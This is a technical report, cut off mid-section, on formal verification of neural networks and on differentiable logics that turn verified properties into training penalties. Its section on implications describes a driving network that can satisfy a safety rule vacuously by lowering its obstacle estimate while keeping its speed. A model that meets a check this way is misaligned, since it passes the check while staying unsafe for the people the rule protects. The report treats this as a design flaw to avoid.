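# Turning formal verification violations into training penalties for safety, fairness and robustness

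## What a verifier checks and how a network is trained

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a precise requirement on its behaviour. It proves that the network meets the requirement on every input in a stated region, finds an input on which the network fails, or runs out of time. The requirement may be a safety rule for an aircraft controller, equal treatment of people who differ only in sex or race, or resistance to small disturbances of an image. Ordinary training often produces networks that break such requirements, so researchers have tried to build the requirements into training. They measure how badly the network breaks each one, multiply the result by a weight, and add the product to the quantity that training minimises.

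### The network and its loss

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers (sensor readings, pixel brightnesses) into another (often a score for each possible answer). It works in layers. Each layer multiplies the values from the layer before by a matrix $W_i$, adds a vector $B_i$, and passes every result through a simple non-linear function. Work on verification most often uses the ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

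$$V_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i V_{i-1} + B_i).$$

The entries of all the matrices and vectors are the network's parameters, written together as $\theta$, and the whole function is written $f_\theta$. Engineers also call the parameters "weights", but this report uses that word only for the numbers that multiply penalties.

Training sets the parameters from examples. Each example pairs an input $x$ with a desired output $y$, and a loss function $\ell$ gives a number that grows as the network's output departs from $y$. The average over the data is the task loss, $L(\theta)$. Gradient descent lowers it in small steps. At each step the software computes the gradient, the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to every parameter, and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

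$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The task loss depends only on the examples. Between and beyond them the network may do anything that happens to fit.

### Properties

A property is a precise requirement on the network's behaviour, and most take the form "for all inputs $x$ that meet $P$, the output meets $Q$":

$$\forall x:\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f_\theta(x)).$$

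*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes the verifier's job as deciding whether the formula holds or producing a counterexample, an input that meets $P$ but whose output does not meet $Q$.

The oldest standard example of a safety property comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers explored replacing a lookup table of more than two gigabytes with 45 small networks that fit in three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to an intruding aircraft, its direction, its heading and both aircraft's speeds. It scores five advisories ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) specifies ten properties for these networks. Property 3 covers an intruder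 straight ahead and approaching. Its $P$ requires a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, a direction within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, a nearly opposite heading (at least 3.10 radians), and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft itself and 960 for the intruder. Its $Q$ requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score, which permits any of the four turns.

The region for local robustness comes from a data point rather than from an engineer's knowledge of the domain. A classifier is robust at an input $x$ with radius $\delta$ if it gives the same label to every $x'$ in a small box around $x$, where each coordinate differs from that of $x$ by at most $\delta$. When Katz and colleagues checked five arbitrary inputs of one ACAS Xu network, one input had a counterexample at radius 0.05, while another was provably robust at 0.1. A robustness result therefore holds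 only for the boxes checked, and researchers usually report the share of test inputs that are verified as robust.

Individual fairness requires a network that scores loan applicants, for example, to give the same decision to any two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute such as sex. *SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) uses a version with a tolerance, in which the two scores may differ by at most $\epsilon$. This version doesn't guarantee the same decision, because a tiny difference in score can flip the result for an applicant at the threshold. Both versions also hold fixed any other attribute that correlates with the protected one. To check a property over pairs, a verifier typically analyses two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs. It also has to search the whole input space, whereas a robustness check covers only a box.

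*Property-Driven Training*, a tutorial for Vehicle, a language in which users write network properties, gives a small example of how far training on data alone gets a network towards such properties. It tests the robustness of a clothing-image classifier around 500 images at four increasing radii. The verifier succeeded on 413 images at the smallest radius, and on 149, 19 and 0 as the radius grew.

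### Three answers, and what they cost

"Proved" means that no input in the region, tested or not, violates the property. A counterexample is a specific input that does, and anyone can check it by running the network on it. "Unknown" covers every other outcome, mostly timeouts, and gives no information about whether the property holds.

Many verification algorithms assume that a network computes with exact real numbers, but deployed software rounds at every step, which is a weak point in the proofs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field's annual contest handles this for counterexamples. The organisers run each submitted input through the same software and classify separately those that violate the property only if an output error of up to $10^{-4}$ is allowed. When an output lies right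 at the boundary of the property, the verdict can depend on the order in which a processor adds numbers.

Exact checking is hard because of the ReLUs. Each ReLU is either active, passing its input on, or inactive, returning zero. Once every state is fixed, the network is a linear function that standard methods handle easily, but a network with $n$ ReLUs has up to $2^n$ combinations of states. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so the upper limit is about $10^{90}$ combinations.

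Could a cleverer method avoid the explosion in every case? Probably not, since Katz and colleagues proved the problem NP-complete. Their argument starts from 3-SAT, a classic problem in logic. It asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses, where each clause demands that at least one of three terms be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU checks a clause:

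$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)).$$

This equals 1 if any of the three terms is 1, and 0 if none is. A final node adds up the results for all $m$ clauses, so the output reaches $m$ exactly when every clause holds. A few more ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach $m$ would also solve 3-SAT quickly, and no known algorithm does that for all cases. One run of the network is enough to confirm a counterexample, but there may be no short proof that none exists, and this difference matters for training.

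NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and verification has been easier in practice. Katz and colleagues took just under eight hours and about 52,000 case splits in total to prove property 3 on all 42 networks it applies to. They ran out of time on property 7, which covers a very large region, and on four networks for property 1. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, including these, within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

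The organisers awarded points for a proof or a valid counterexample, gave none for "unknown", and penalised wrong answers heavily. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, computes limits on the network's output over a region of inputs and splits the problem into smaller cases where those limits are too loose. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The share it settled varies widely with the kind of network, as these results show.

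| Benchmark | Network | Proved | Counterexample | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | aircraft advisories, 13,000 parameters | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| safeNLP | sentence classifiers, 4,000 parameters | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 | image classifiers, 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| Certified training | image classifiers already trained for provable robustness | 27 | 11 | 60 |
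| Vision transformers | image classifiers, about 70,000 parameters | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| VGGNet16 | image classifier, 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 18 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network in the table was fully solved, but some of its problems perturb only a single pixel. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller, yet the winner left 77 of their 200 problems unsolved. (Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the benchmark's designers had removed nearly every image with a known counterexample, so a false proof would be hard to detect on this set.) For the certified-training row, the proposer deliberately picked slow cases. Over all 60,000 checks on those networks, α,β-CROWN timed out on about 5 per cent, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per check.

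The safeNLP row is the closest to language, but it is still far from verifying a chatbot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier then checks only the small classifier that reads those numbers, not the language model.

### The cycle of training, verifying and retraining

The obvious use for a counterexample is to train on it. After training a network, developers run the verifier, add any counterexample to the training data with the correct output, then retrain and verify again. Katz and colleagues planned to do this for property 8, after their tool found an input on which an ACAS Xu network disagreed with the original lookup table.

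Training on violations can go wrong in three ways. First, retraining changes all the parameters at once, so fixing one violation may create another, which only a new verification can detect. Second, training may target a different property from the one the verifier checks. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, point out that robustness has several definitions and that training for one does not necessarily achieve another. For example, limiting how much the outputs change is different from keeping the predicted label the same. Third, the property itself is sometimes wrong. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and slow. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples on 35 networks, which an automatic loop would have retrained to remove them. They then learned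 that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory.

SMiLE, by Francobaldi and colleagues, attaches two simple functions to the network that set lower and upper limits on its internal values, and clips the values to stay between them. The search for a counterexample can then use these limits and ignore the complicated part of the network. During training, the method looks for a pair of inputs with a large violation, adds a penalty for that pair to the loss, takes a gradient step and increases the penalty's weight. Once the pair is repaired, it looks for a new one. A last phase ignores the data and adjusts parameters until the search proves that no violating pair remains. If that phase succeeds, the guarantee covers the whole input space. However, the simple limits are looser than the network they enclose, so the method may suppress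 behaviour that never broke the property.

Without such a design, calling an exact verifier at every gradient step is rarely practical. In 2026, α,β-CROWN took roughly two seconds for many of the ACAS Xu proofs. With one such call per step, verification alone would take more than two days over a training run of 100,000 steps, for one property of a very small network.

### From a verdict to a penalty

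Even an instant verifier could not guide gradient descent if it returned only yes or no. Vehicle's tutorial uses the requirement $f(0) > 2$. Suppose the network outputs 1.30, and a small change to one parameter would raise that to 1.31. The verdict is "false" both before and after the change. Its derivative is zero until the output reaches 2, where the verdict jumps and has no derivative.

The remedy is to replace the verdict with a violation size, which measures how far the output is from meeting the property. Here that is $2 - f(0)$, which falls from 0.70 to 0.69 under the same small change, so the optimiser can use it to find the right direction. The tutorial prints the difference as $f(0) - 2$, but minimising that would push the output down, away from the requirement. Most methods use a hinge penalty, $\max(0,\, 2 - f(0))$, which is zero for every output of 2 or more, so that the penalty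 stops pushing the output up once the property holds.

With $k$ properties, the quantity that training minimises becomes

$$J(\theta) = L(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, R_i(\theta),$$

where $R_i$ is the penalty for property $i$ and $w_i$ is its penalty weight. Flinkow and colleagues write the case of a single property as $\lambda L + (1-\lambda) R$, with $R$ taken at the worst input in the region. Dividing by $\lambda$ shows that this is the same objective with $w = (1-\lambda)/\lambda$. An even split gives a weight of 1, and $\lambda = 0.9$ gives a weight of one ninth.

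The formula is short because it does not spell out three choices: how to measure a violation, which inputs to measure it on, and how much weight to give it.

For property 3 of ACAS Xu, a natural measure of violation is the lowest score among the four turns minus the score for "clear of conflict", cut off at zero. The square of that measure would be zero on exactly the same outputs, but its gradient would be large for large violations and close to zero for small ones. Requirements that join several conditions with "and", "or" and "if" need translation rules, and different rules produce different penalties for the same requirement.

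The choice of inputs matters just as much. Training can penalise a single counterexample, the worst input found by a quick search (an attack), or a provable upper limit on the violation over the whole region. The penalty can be too small because the search missed the worst input, or too large because the limit is loose.

The weight has to convert between units and also express how much worse it is to break one property than another. A violation of an ACAS Xu property might measure 50 on a scale where another property caps a score at 1,500, while a fairness gap between two probabilities can never exceed 1. With equal weights, the ACAS Xu violation would dominate the penalty. Because the weight is a single number, it can't separate the unit conversion from the relative importance of the properties. Some compromises between properties also can't be reached with any choice of weights.

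## How a logical requirement becomes a number to minimise

One subtraction turns a single comparison into a violation size, but most properties join several comparisons. Property 3 of ACAS Xu holds when at least one of the four turns scores lower than "clear of conflict", so it is an "or" of four comparisons. A classifier with ten labels is robust at an input when the correct label outscores each of the other nine throughout the box, so the requirement at every point of the box is an "and" of nine comparisons. A differentiable logic is a set of rules for translating such a formula, piece by piece, into one real-valued function, called the logical loss, that gradient descent can minimise.

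Several such logics exist, and they give the same property different losses and, more importantly, different gradients. The choice of logic therefore affects which part of the property is repaired first during training.

Suppose a clothing classifier is given a picture of a shirt, and the property requires the probabilities of "sandal" and "boot" to be at most 0.2 each. The network gives sandal $a = 0.3$ and boot $b = 0.6$, exceeding the first limit by 0.1 and the second by 0.4.

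### DL2: sums and products

Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, designed one of the first logics meant specifically for neural networks. Writing $\wedge$ for "and" and $\vee$ for "or", its main rules are

$$L(s \le t) = \max(s - t,\, 0), \qquad L(\varphi \wedge \psi) = L(\varphi) + L(\psi), \qquad L(\varphi \vee \psi) = L(\varphi)\cdot L(\psi).$$

A formula scores 0 when it holds. In the example, "and" gives $0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5$. If the property required only one of the two limits, "or" would give $0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.04$.

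A table in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, by Flinkow and colleagues, swaps the sum and the product, using the product for "and" and the sum for "or". This must be a mistake, because with a product for "and", the loss would drop to zero as soon as the network met either limit, however badly it broke the other.

DL2 has no rule for "not", so it rewrites the formula until "not" disappears. For example, "not ($s \le t$)" becomes "$t < s$", and "not ($\varphi$ and $\psi$)" becomes "not $\varphi$, or not $\psi$". A strict inequality $t < s$ then becomes "$t \le s$ and $t \ne s$", where the second part adds a fixed penalty $\xi$ if the two sides are equal and nothing otherwise. This penalty distinguishes $t = s$ from $t < s$ but contributes no gradient.

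Multiplying the violations together makes the loss and its slope very sensitive to their size. If each of the four comparisons in ACAS Xu's property 3 fails by 0.1, the loss is 0.0001 and its slope with respect to each violation is 0.001. If each fails by 50, the loss is 6.25 million and the slope is 125,000. No single penalty weight suits both cases. The simpler measure for this property, the lowest turn score minus the score for "clear of conflict", grows only from 0.1 to 50 over the same range.

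### Fuzzy logics: truth between 0 and 1

Fuzzy logics are much older than deep learning. They give every statement a degree of truth, from 0 for false to 1 for true, and one minus that degree can serve as a loss. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen studied them in this role in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020). For two statements with truths $x$ and $y$, the three best-known versions use these rules:

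| Logic | $x$ and $y$ | $x$ or $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | $\min(x, y)$ | $\max(x, y)$ |
| Łukasiewicz | $\max(x + y - 1,\ 0)$ | $\min(x + y,\ 1)$ |
| Product | $xy$ | $x + y - xy$ |

"Not" is usually $1 - x$. (The negation that traditionally belongs to Gödel and product logic gives 1 if $x = 0$ and 0 otherwise, which is flat almost everywhere and therefore useless for training.)

These rules need truths to start from, and a network's raw outputs are not truths. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, fill the gap with a relative comparison:

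$$\text{truth of } (s \le t) \;=\; 1 - \frac{\max(s - t,\, 0)}{|s| + |t|}.$$

Under this rule "$21 \le 20$" is as false as "$21{,}000 \le 20{,}000$", whereas DL2 gives violations of 1 and 1,000. An engineer may want this when outputs come in different units. But the formula fails when the right-hand side is zero, because the fraction is then 1 for any positive $s$. The statement counts as completely false and the slope is zero, whether $s$ is 0.001 or 1,000. Rewriting "$y_1 \le y_2$" as the logically equivalent "$y_1 - y_2 \le 0$" therefore removes the gradient.

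In the shirt example, the two parts have truth values of 0.8 and 0.5. Their "and" is 0.5 in Gödel logic, 0.3 in Łukasiewicz logic and 0.4 in product logic.

### Signal temporal logic: margins that can be positive or negative

Signal temporal logic describes behaviour over time, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Each formula has a score called robustness, written $\rho$, which is positive when the formula holds and negative when it fails. Robustness here means a safety margin, not resistance to small disturbances. *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) sets out the traditional rules for calculating it. The score of a comparison is its margin, "not" flips the sign, "and" takes the minimum and "or" takes the maximum. "Always" takes the minimum over time and "eventually" takes the maximum. If a robot must always stay at least 5 metres from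 a wall and its distances at three moments are 9, 6 and 7 metres, the margins are 4, 1 and 2, so its robustness is 1. The loss to minimise is $-\rho$, which is $-1$ in this example.

Varnai and Dimarogonas objected to the minimum because progress on any part except the worst one leaves the score unchanged. They replaced it with an average that puts most of its weight on the worst part. When at least one part fails, their "and" is

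$$\rho = m\,\frac{\sum_i u_i\, e^{d_i}}{\sum_i u_i}, \qquad d_i = \frac{\rho_i}{m} - 1, \qquad u_i = e^{\nu d_i},$$

where $m$ is the worst margin. The factor $u_i$ is 1 for the worst part and smaller for any better one. A similar formula covers the case where every part holds. As $\nu$ grows, the score approaches the plain minimum; their own simulations used $\nu = 3$.

### Quantitative Linear Logic: a smooth maximum

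The newest of these logics is Quantitative Linear Logic, or QLL, which Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, tested as a training loss. Its losses cover the whole real line, with zero or less meaning that the formula holds. The comparison $s \le t$ scores $s - t$, "not" flips the sign, and the other two rules are

$$a \wedge b = \tfrac{1}{p}\log\!\left(e^{pa} + e^{pb}\right), \qquad a \vee b = -\tfrac{1}{p}\log\!\left(e^{-pa} + e^{-pb}\right).$$

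Here $a$ and $b$ are the losses of the two parts. The first rule is a smoothed maximum and the second a smoothed minimum. The parameter $p$, called hardness, sets how closely they follow the exact maximum and minimum.

The translation was designed to use only operations that machine learning already relies on. For robust classification, the requirement that the correct label $c$ score highest becomes $\frac{1}{p}\log\sum_i e^{p(y_i - y_c)}$, where $y_i$ is the network's raw score for label $i$. At $p = 1$ this equals cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers already minimise.

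The smoothing has a cost. With $p = 5$, two parts that each hold with a loss of $-0.1$ combine to

$$-0.1 + \tfrac{1}{5}\log 2 \approx -0.1 + 0.139 = +0.039,$$

which reads as a violation although nothing is wrong. For two parts the error is never more than $\log 2 / p$, and for $n$ parts never more than $\log n / p$. It always makes "and" too strict. With "or" it goes the other way: two parts that both fail by 0.1 combine to $-0.039$, so a formula with no true part reads as satisfied. For safety work that second error is the worse one.

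A value of 0.139 is large for probabilities with a limit of 0.2 but hardly matters for aircraft scores in the hundreds. Changing the units of a violation therefore has the same effect as changing $p$. Varnai and Dimarogonas's operation avoids this because multiplying every margin by 10 multiplies the result by 10.

### The same property in every logic

The table gives the loss for the shirt example, first when both limits must hold and then when one is enough. The slopes show how the loss changes with $a$, the probability of sandal, and $b$, the probability of boot. Gradient descent lowers a probability when its slope is positive and doesn't change it when the slope is zero.

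| Logic | "and": loss | Slopes in $a$, $b$ | "or": loss | Slopes in $a$, $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 0.50 | 1, 1 | 0.04 | 0.4, 0.1 |
| Gödel | 0.50 | 0, 0.63 | 0.20 | 1.6, 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.70 | 1.6, 0.63 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Product | 0.60 | 0.8, 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.8, 0.13 |
| Temporal logic, minimum | 0.40 | 0, 1 | 0.10 | 1, 0 |
| Temporal logic, Varnai and Dimarogonas ($\nu = 3$) | 0.38 | −0.09, 0.97 | 0.10 | 1.00, 0.00 |
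| QLL ($p = 5$) | 0.44 | 0.18, 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.82, 0.18 |

The slopes are more informative than the losses, which are on different scales and can't be compared across rows. For "and", one would expect the stronger push to be on the boot, which is further over its limit. QLL and both temporal versions do this, while DL2 pushes equally on both. Łukasiewicz and product logic push harder on the sandal, because the relative comparison flattens out as a violation grows. For "or", the easiest repair is to bring the sandal under its limit, and every logic except Łukasiewicz's favours that.

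The negative slope in the sixth row is correct, and it means that gradient descent on that loss would slightly raise the sandal's probability, which is already too high. Varnai and Dimarogonas show that this must happen somewhere for any operation with all the properties they wanted. If two parts both have a margin of $-1$ and only one improves, the combined score has to rise at first, because one of those properties is that partial progress counts. But as the improving part's margin grows without limit, the other properties force the score back to $-1$, the margin of the part that still fails. The score therefore has to fall somewhere along the way, and the shirt example is in the range where it falls.

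### Soundness

A logic is sound if its loss correctly separates networks that meet the property from those that do not. For DL2, Fischer and colleagues prove that the loss is 0 exactly when the formula holds. The proof goes rule by rule, using the facts that a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are, and a product is zero only if at least one of them is. In temporal logic, the sign of $\rho$ shows whether the formula holds, both with the minimum and with Varnai and Dimarogonas's replacement for it.

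Łukasiewicz logic fails this test, as the example in the table shows. The truth values 0.8 and 0.5 add up to more than 1, so "sandal at most 0.2 or boot at most 0.2" counts as completely true even though the network exceeds both limits. The loss would be zero, so training would stop.

QLL is sound only in the limit $p = \infty$, where its rules become the plain maximum and minimum. At finite $p$, half of the guarantee still holds for formulas built from "and" alone. The smoothed maximum is never below the true one, so a total of zero or less means that every part holds. Formulas that contain "or" lose this half of the guarantee too. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues list the lack of a proven bound between the smoothed loss and the real property as a limitation of their work.

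In *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) question the value of DL2's kind of soundness. They argue that the loss is never exactly 0 in practice, and that a theorem about that one value does not explain why lowering the loss from 3 to 1 should bring a network closer to satisfying the property. This is a fair point about a loss averaged over thousands of inputs, but a weaker one about a single input, where a DL2 loss often does reach exactly 0. Their alternative is a theorem for finite $p$ that equates $e^{-\text{loss}}$ with a degree of satisfaction defined inside the logic. This gives every value of the loss a logical meaning, but it does not turn a small positive loss into the yes-or-no verdict that a verifier gives.

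Even if the loss is perfectly sound, a value of zero guarantees that the requirement holds only at the inputs where training evaluates the loss, not at other points in the same region.

### Vanishing gradients and shadow-lifting

A loss can be sound and still fail to guide training if its gradient is zero where the property does not hold. Fischer and colleagues give an example with two numbers that should both equal 1 but currently equal 0.2. The Łukasiewicz rule gives "both equal 1" a truth value of $\max(0.2 + 0.2 - 1,\, 0) = 0$. A small increase in either number leaves this value at 0, so the optimiser gets no direction. This happens whenever the two truth values add up to less than 1, which is when the network is far from meeting the requirement and a gradient would be most useful. DL2's loss at the same point is $0.8 + 0.8$, and it falls by as much as either number rises.

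Slopes shrink more gradually in product logic. The slope of $xy$ in $x$ is $y$, so if two parts each have a truth of 0.05, the slope for each is only 0.05. With ten parts at 0.5 each, every slope is $0.5^9$, or about 0.002. Minimising the negative logarithm of the truth avoids this, because the logarithm turns the product into a sum.

The minimum in Gödel and temporal logic has a different fault: it passes the whole gradient to the worst part and none to the others. Varnai and Dimarogonas call this shadowing, and they call an operation $A$ shadow-lifting if every part keeps a positive slope when all parts score the same:

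$$\frac{d}{dt}\, A(r, \dots, r,\; r + t,\; r, \dots, r)\Big|_{t=0} > 0 \qquad \text{for every score } r \neq 0 \text{ and every position of } r + t.$$

DL2's sum, the product rule, and Varnai and Dimarogonas's own operation all meet this condition. The last has a negative slope in the table, but the condition applies only at points where all parts are equal. QLL meets a stronger version because its slopes are positive at all finite values.

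Raising $p$ makes QLL more exact but brings back the shadowing that QLL was meant to fix, because a positive slope can still be too small to matter. In the shirt example, raising $p$ from 5 to 50 reduces the largest possible error from 0.139 to 0.014, but it also reduces the sandal's share of the gradient from 18 per cent to about 0.00003 per cent.

The harm from shadowing is less clear than the theory suggests. With the minimum, training works on the worst part until another part becomes the worst, then switches to that one, which is slow but can still work. Varnai and Dimarogonas compared the rules on one simulated robot that had to keep visiting two places, using a learning method that tries random variations instead of following gradients. Their own rule completed the task 20 to 25 per cent sooner than the minimum. When the search had no guidance, though, their rule found a feasible solution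 in 60 per cent of 25 runs, compared with 84 per cent for the minimum.

### Why no logic has everything

Ordinary "and" has two other properties. It is idempotent, which means that "A and A" is the same as "A", and associative, which means that the brackets don't matter in "A and B and C". Varnai and Dimarogonas show that no operation on real numbers can be idempotent, associative and shadow-lifting at once.

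No operation for combining scores can be associative, idempotent and shadow-lifting. Suppose three parts have scores $1$, $1$ and $1 + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Associativity lets us combine the two 1s first, and idempotence makes the result 1, which leaves the pair $1$ and $1 + \epsilon$. The scores $1$, $1 + \epsilon$ and $1 + \epsilon$ reduce to the same pair if we combine the last two first, so both triples must get the same total. But the second triple is the first with one part improved, so a shadow-lifting operation must score it higher.

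The result needs all three conditions. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan leave out idempotence and quote it as a conflict between associativity and shadow-lifting alone, but DL2's sum has both properties. Varnai and Dimarogonas's wording makes this mistake easy, since they assume idempotence throughout.

Every designer of a logic therefore has to give something up, and each choice affects training in its own way.

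Gödel logic and traditional temporal logic give up shadow-lifting, with the consequences described above.

Conjunction is not idempotent in DL2 or product logic. In DL2, stating a requirement twice doubles its loss and its gradient. Overlapping requirements are common, and a property that breaks down into nine comparisons can easily outweigh one with a single comparison, so the way an engineer writes the specification implicitly weights the penalties. Conjunction in QLL is not idempotent either, but the effect is milder. Repeating a requirement on its own only adds the constant $\log 2 / p$, which has no gradient, but repeating it within a longer conjunction gives it a larger share of the gradient.

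Varnai and Dimarogonas gave up associativity, so two engineers who write the same property with different brackets will train on different losses. With $\nu = 3$, three parts that fail by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.380 if the two equal parts are combined first, and 0.360 if one of them is combined with the worst part first. Combining all three at once gives 0.363, so the differences in this example are small.

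The same paper's second impossibility result is that no "and" can be sound, idempotent and smooth everywhere. If one part has a margin of 0 and the other has a positive margin, soundness and continuity require the total to be 0, however large the positive margin is. So at the point where both margins are 0, the total has zero slope as either margin rises alone, and a smooth function would also have to be flat as both rise together. But idempotence requires the total to rise at the same rate as the margins when they rise together. The function therefore has a kink at that point, which is on the border between meeting the property and breaking it, where training often ends up.

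### Losses that stop at zero and losses that go below it

DL2's loss is a hinge penalty, so it stops at zero once the requirement is met. The fuzzy losses also stop at zero under the comparison rule above, which gives every true comparison a truth of 1. The temporal logic and QLL losses can go below zero. If the sandal's probability falls to 0.15, the DL2 score for that part is 0 and the QLL score is $-0.05$. Lowering the probability further to 0.05 leaves the DL2 score at 0 but reduces the QLL score to $-0.15$, so training on QLL keeps pushing the probability down after the network has met the limit.

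Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues see a loss that can go negative as an advantage, because training has to search each region for the input with the largest loss. If the search starts from an input where the property holds, a loss that stops at zero may be completely flat around that input, giving the search no direction towards a violation. With a loss that goes negative, the search can climb from $-0.3$ to $-0.1$ and then cross zero.

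The argument holds for a search that maximises the property's own loss. However, Fischer and colleagues had already avoided the problem in 2019 by minimising the loss of the negated property instead. That loss is positive wherever the property holds and shrinks as the search approaches a violation, so the search can have a useful gradient even where the training penalty is zero.

When a loss can be negative, satisfying a property by a wider margin keeps lowering it, and in a sum of several penalties this can cancel out a violation of another property. Replacing the final loss $R$ with $\max(0, R)$ restores a hinge penalty.

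### Implications and false premises

"If A then B" is true whenever A is false, which logicians call vacuous truth. A model can therefore learn to satisfy a safety rule of this form by making A false, without becoming any safer.

Consider a network that outputs both a probability $s$ that there is an obstacle ahead and a speed $v$. The rule says that if $s$ is at least 0.5, then $v$ must be at most 0.2. DL2 treats this as "not A, or B", so away from the boundary its loss is

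$$\max(s - 0.5,\, 0)\cdot \max(v - 0.2,\, 0).$$

With $s = 0.6$ and $v = 0.4$, the loss is $0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$. Its slope is 0.2 in the obstacle probability $s$ and 0.1 in the speed $v$, so gradient descent pushes the obstacle probability down twice as hard as the speed. Once $s$ drops below 0.5, the loss is zero, and the network may drive towards the obstacle as fast as before. A verifier would also find no violation, because the property as written holds.

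Other logics divide the correction between premise and conclusion differently. Łukasiewicz implication is $\min(1 - x + y,\, 1)$ for a premise with truth $x$ and a conclusion with truth $y$. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020) points out that this implication corrects both equally. Gödel implication is 1 if $x \le y$ and $y$ otherwise, so it raises the conclusion and leaves the premise unchanged.

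Van Krieken and his co-authors found that Gödel's version, though seemingly safer, performs poorly in practice, and they argue that lowering the premise is often the right correction. Suppose the rule is "if the picture shows a bicycle, it shows a wheel", and for a picture of a tree the network gives "bicycle" 0.6 and "wheel" 0.1. The sensible correction is to lower "bicycle" rather than raise "wheel". Most pictures do not show a bicycle, so this case comes up far more often than one where "wheel" should be raised. However, the same gradient that corrects the mistake here hides the obstacle in the driving example, and the formula does not distinguish the two cases.

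QLL scores an implication as the conclusion's loss minus the premise's loss. In the driving example the premise scores $-0.1$ and the conclusion $0.2$, so the implication scores $0.3$, with equal slopes in $s$ and $v$. The evasion still works, but it takes longer because $s$ has to fall to $0.3$, where the premise fails by as much as the conclusion. However, this implication differs from the ordinary "if … then". If the premise holds with a loss of $-0.3$ and the conclusion holds with $-0.1$, the implication scores $+0.2$ and counts as violated although both parts are true. QLL's soundness theorem does not rule this out, because it defines an implication as true when the conclusion is at least as true as the premise. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues mostly use the operation in their experiments to compare two outputs, and the definition is right for that purpose.

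The cleanest remedy is to keep the network's outputs out of the premise. In most verification properties the premise describes the input, such as an intruder straight ahead at a certain distance, which training cannot change. In *A General Framework*, Flinkow and colleagues turn the premise into a box of inputs, search only inside it, and translate only the conclusion into a loss. Fischer and colleagues also take simple input conditions out of the formula, because if the distance from the original image and the network's score both appear in one loss, their sizes can differ so much that the search optimises only one of them. Where a rule does have to refer to the network's own detections, something else has to keep those detections accurate, such as labelled examples of obstacles in the task loss.

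### What computers have checked

Many of these properties rest on short handwritten proofs, some of which had gaps. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the main logics in Rocq, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. It covers Gödel, Łukasiewicz and product logic, the related Yager family, DL2 and temporal logic. It does not cover QLL, but Capucci and colleagues credit Janis Bailitis with mechanising that logic separately.

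Affeldt and colleagues used Rocq to confirm shadow-lifting for DL2, product logic, and Varnai and Dimarogonas's operation. For DL2, the proof only has to show that each slope of a sum is 1. For Varnai and Dimarogonas's operation, they first had to formalise L'Hôpital's rule, a standard theorem about limits of fractions. The original paper had worked out only one of the two cases, and the Rocq proof covers both. Affeldt and colleagues also proved that the operation converges to the minimum as $\nu$ grows. At that limit it becomes associative and loses shadow-lifting, as the impossibility theorem requires.

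The formalisation also exposed errors in proofs that members of the team had published earlier, which they then had to fix. They had extended the fuzzy logics with comparisons between real numbers and assumed without proof that the results stayed between 0 and 1.

The DL2 in these proofs differs slightly from the 2019 version. Affeldt and colleagues reverse its signs, so that 0 is the highest value instead of the lowest, and add an implication and a second pair of connectives based on the minimum and maximum. With these additions, DL2 satisfies the standard algebraic laws for logics of this kind. The team also gave it a system of proof rules and used Rocq to check that the system is sound.

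## How a verifier's result becomes a training signal

A logical loss gives a number for one input, but a property covers a whole region. For a region $B$, the quantity that training should lower is the penalty at the worst input,

$$R^*(\theta) = \max_{x \in B} R(\theta, x), \qquad R(\theta, x) = \max(0,\, v(\theta, x)),$$

where $v$ is the violation before the cut-off at zero, so it is negative where the property holds with room to spare. Computing $R^*$ exactly is as hard as verification itself. Training therefore uses a substitute: the penalty at a bad input that a search has found, a penalty computed from a verified bound, or the share of the region that violates the property.

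A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show how the substitutes differ:

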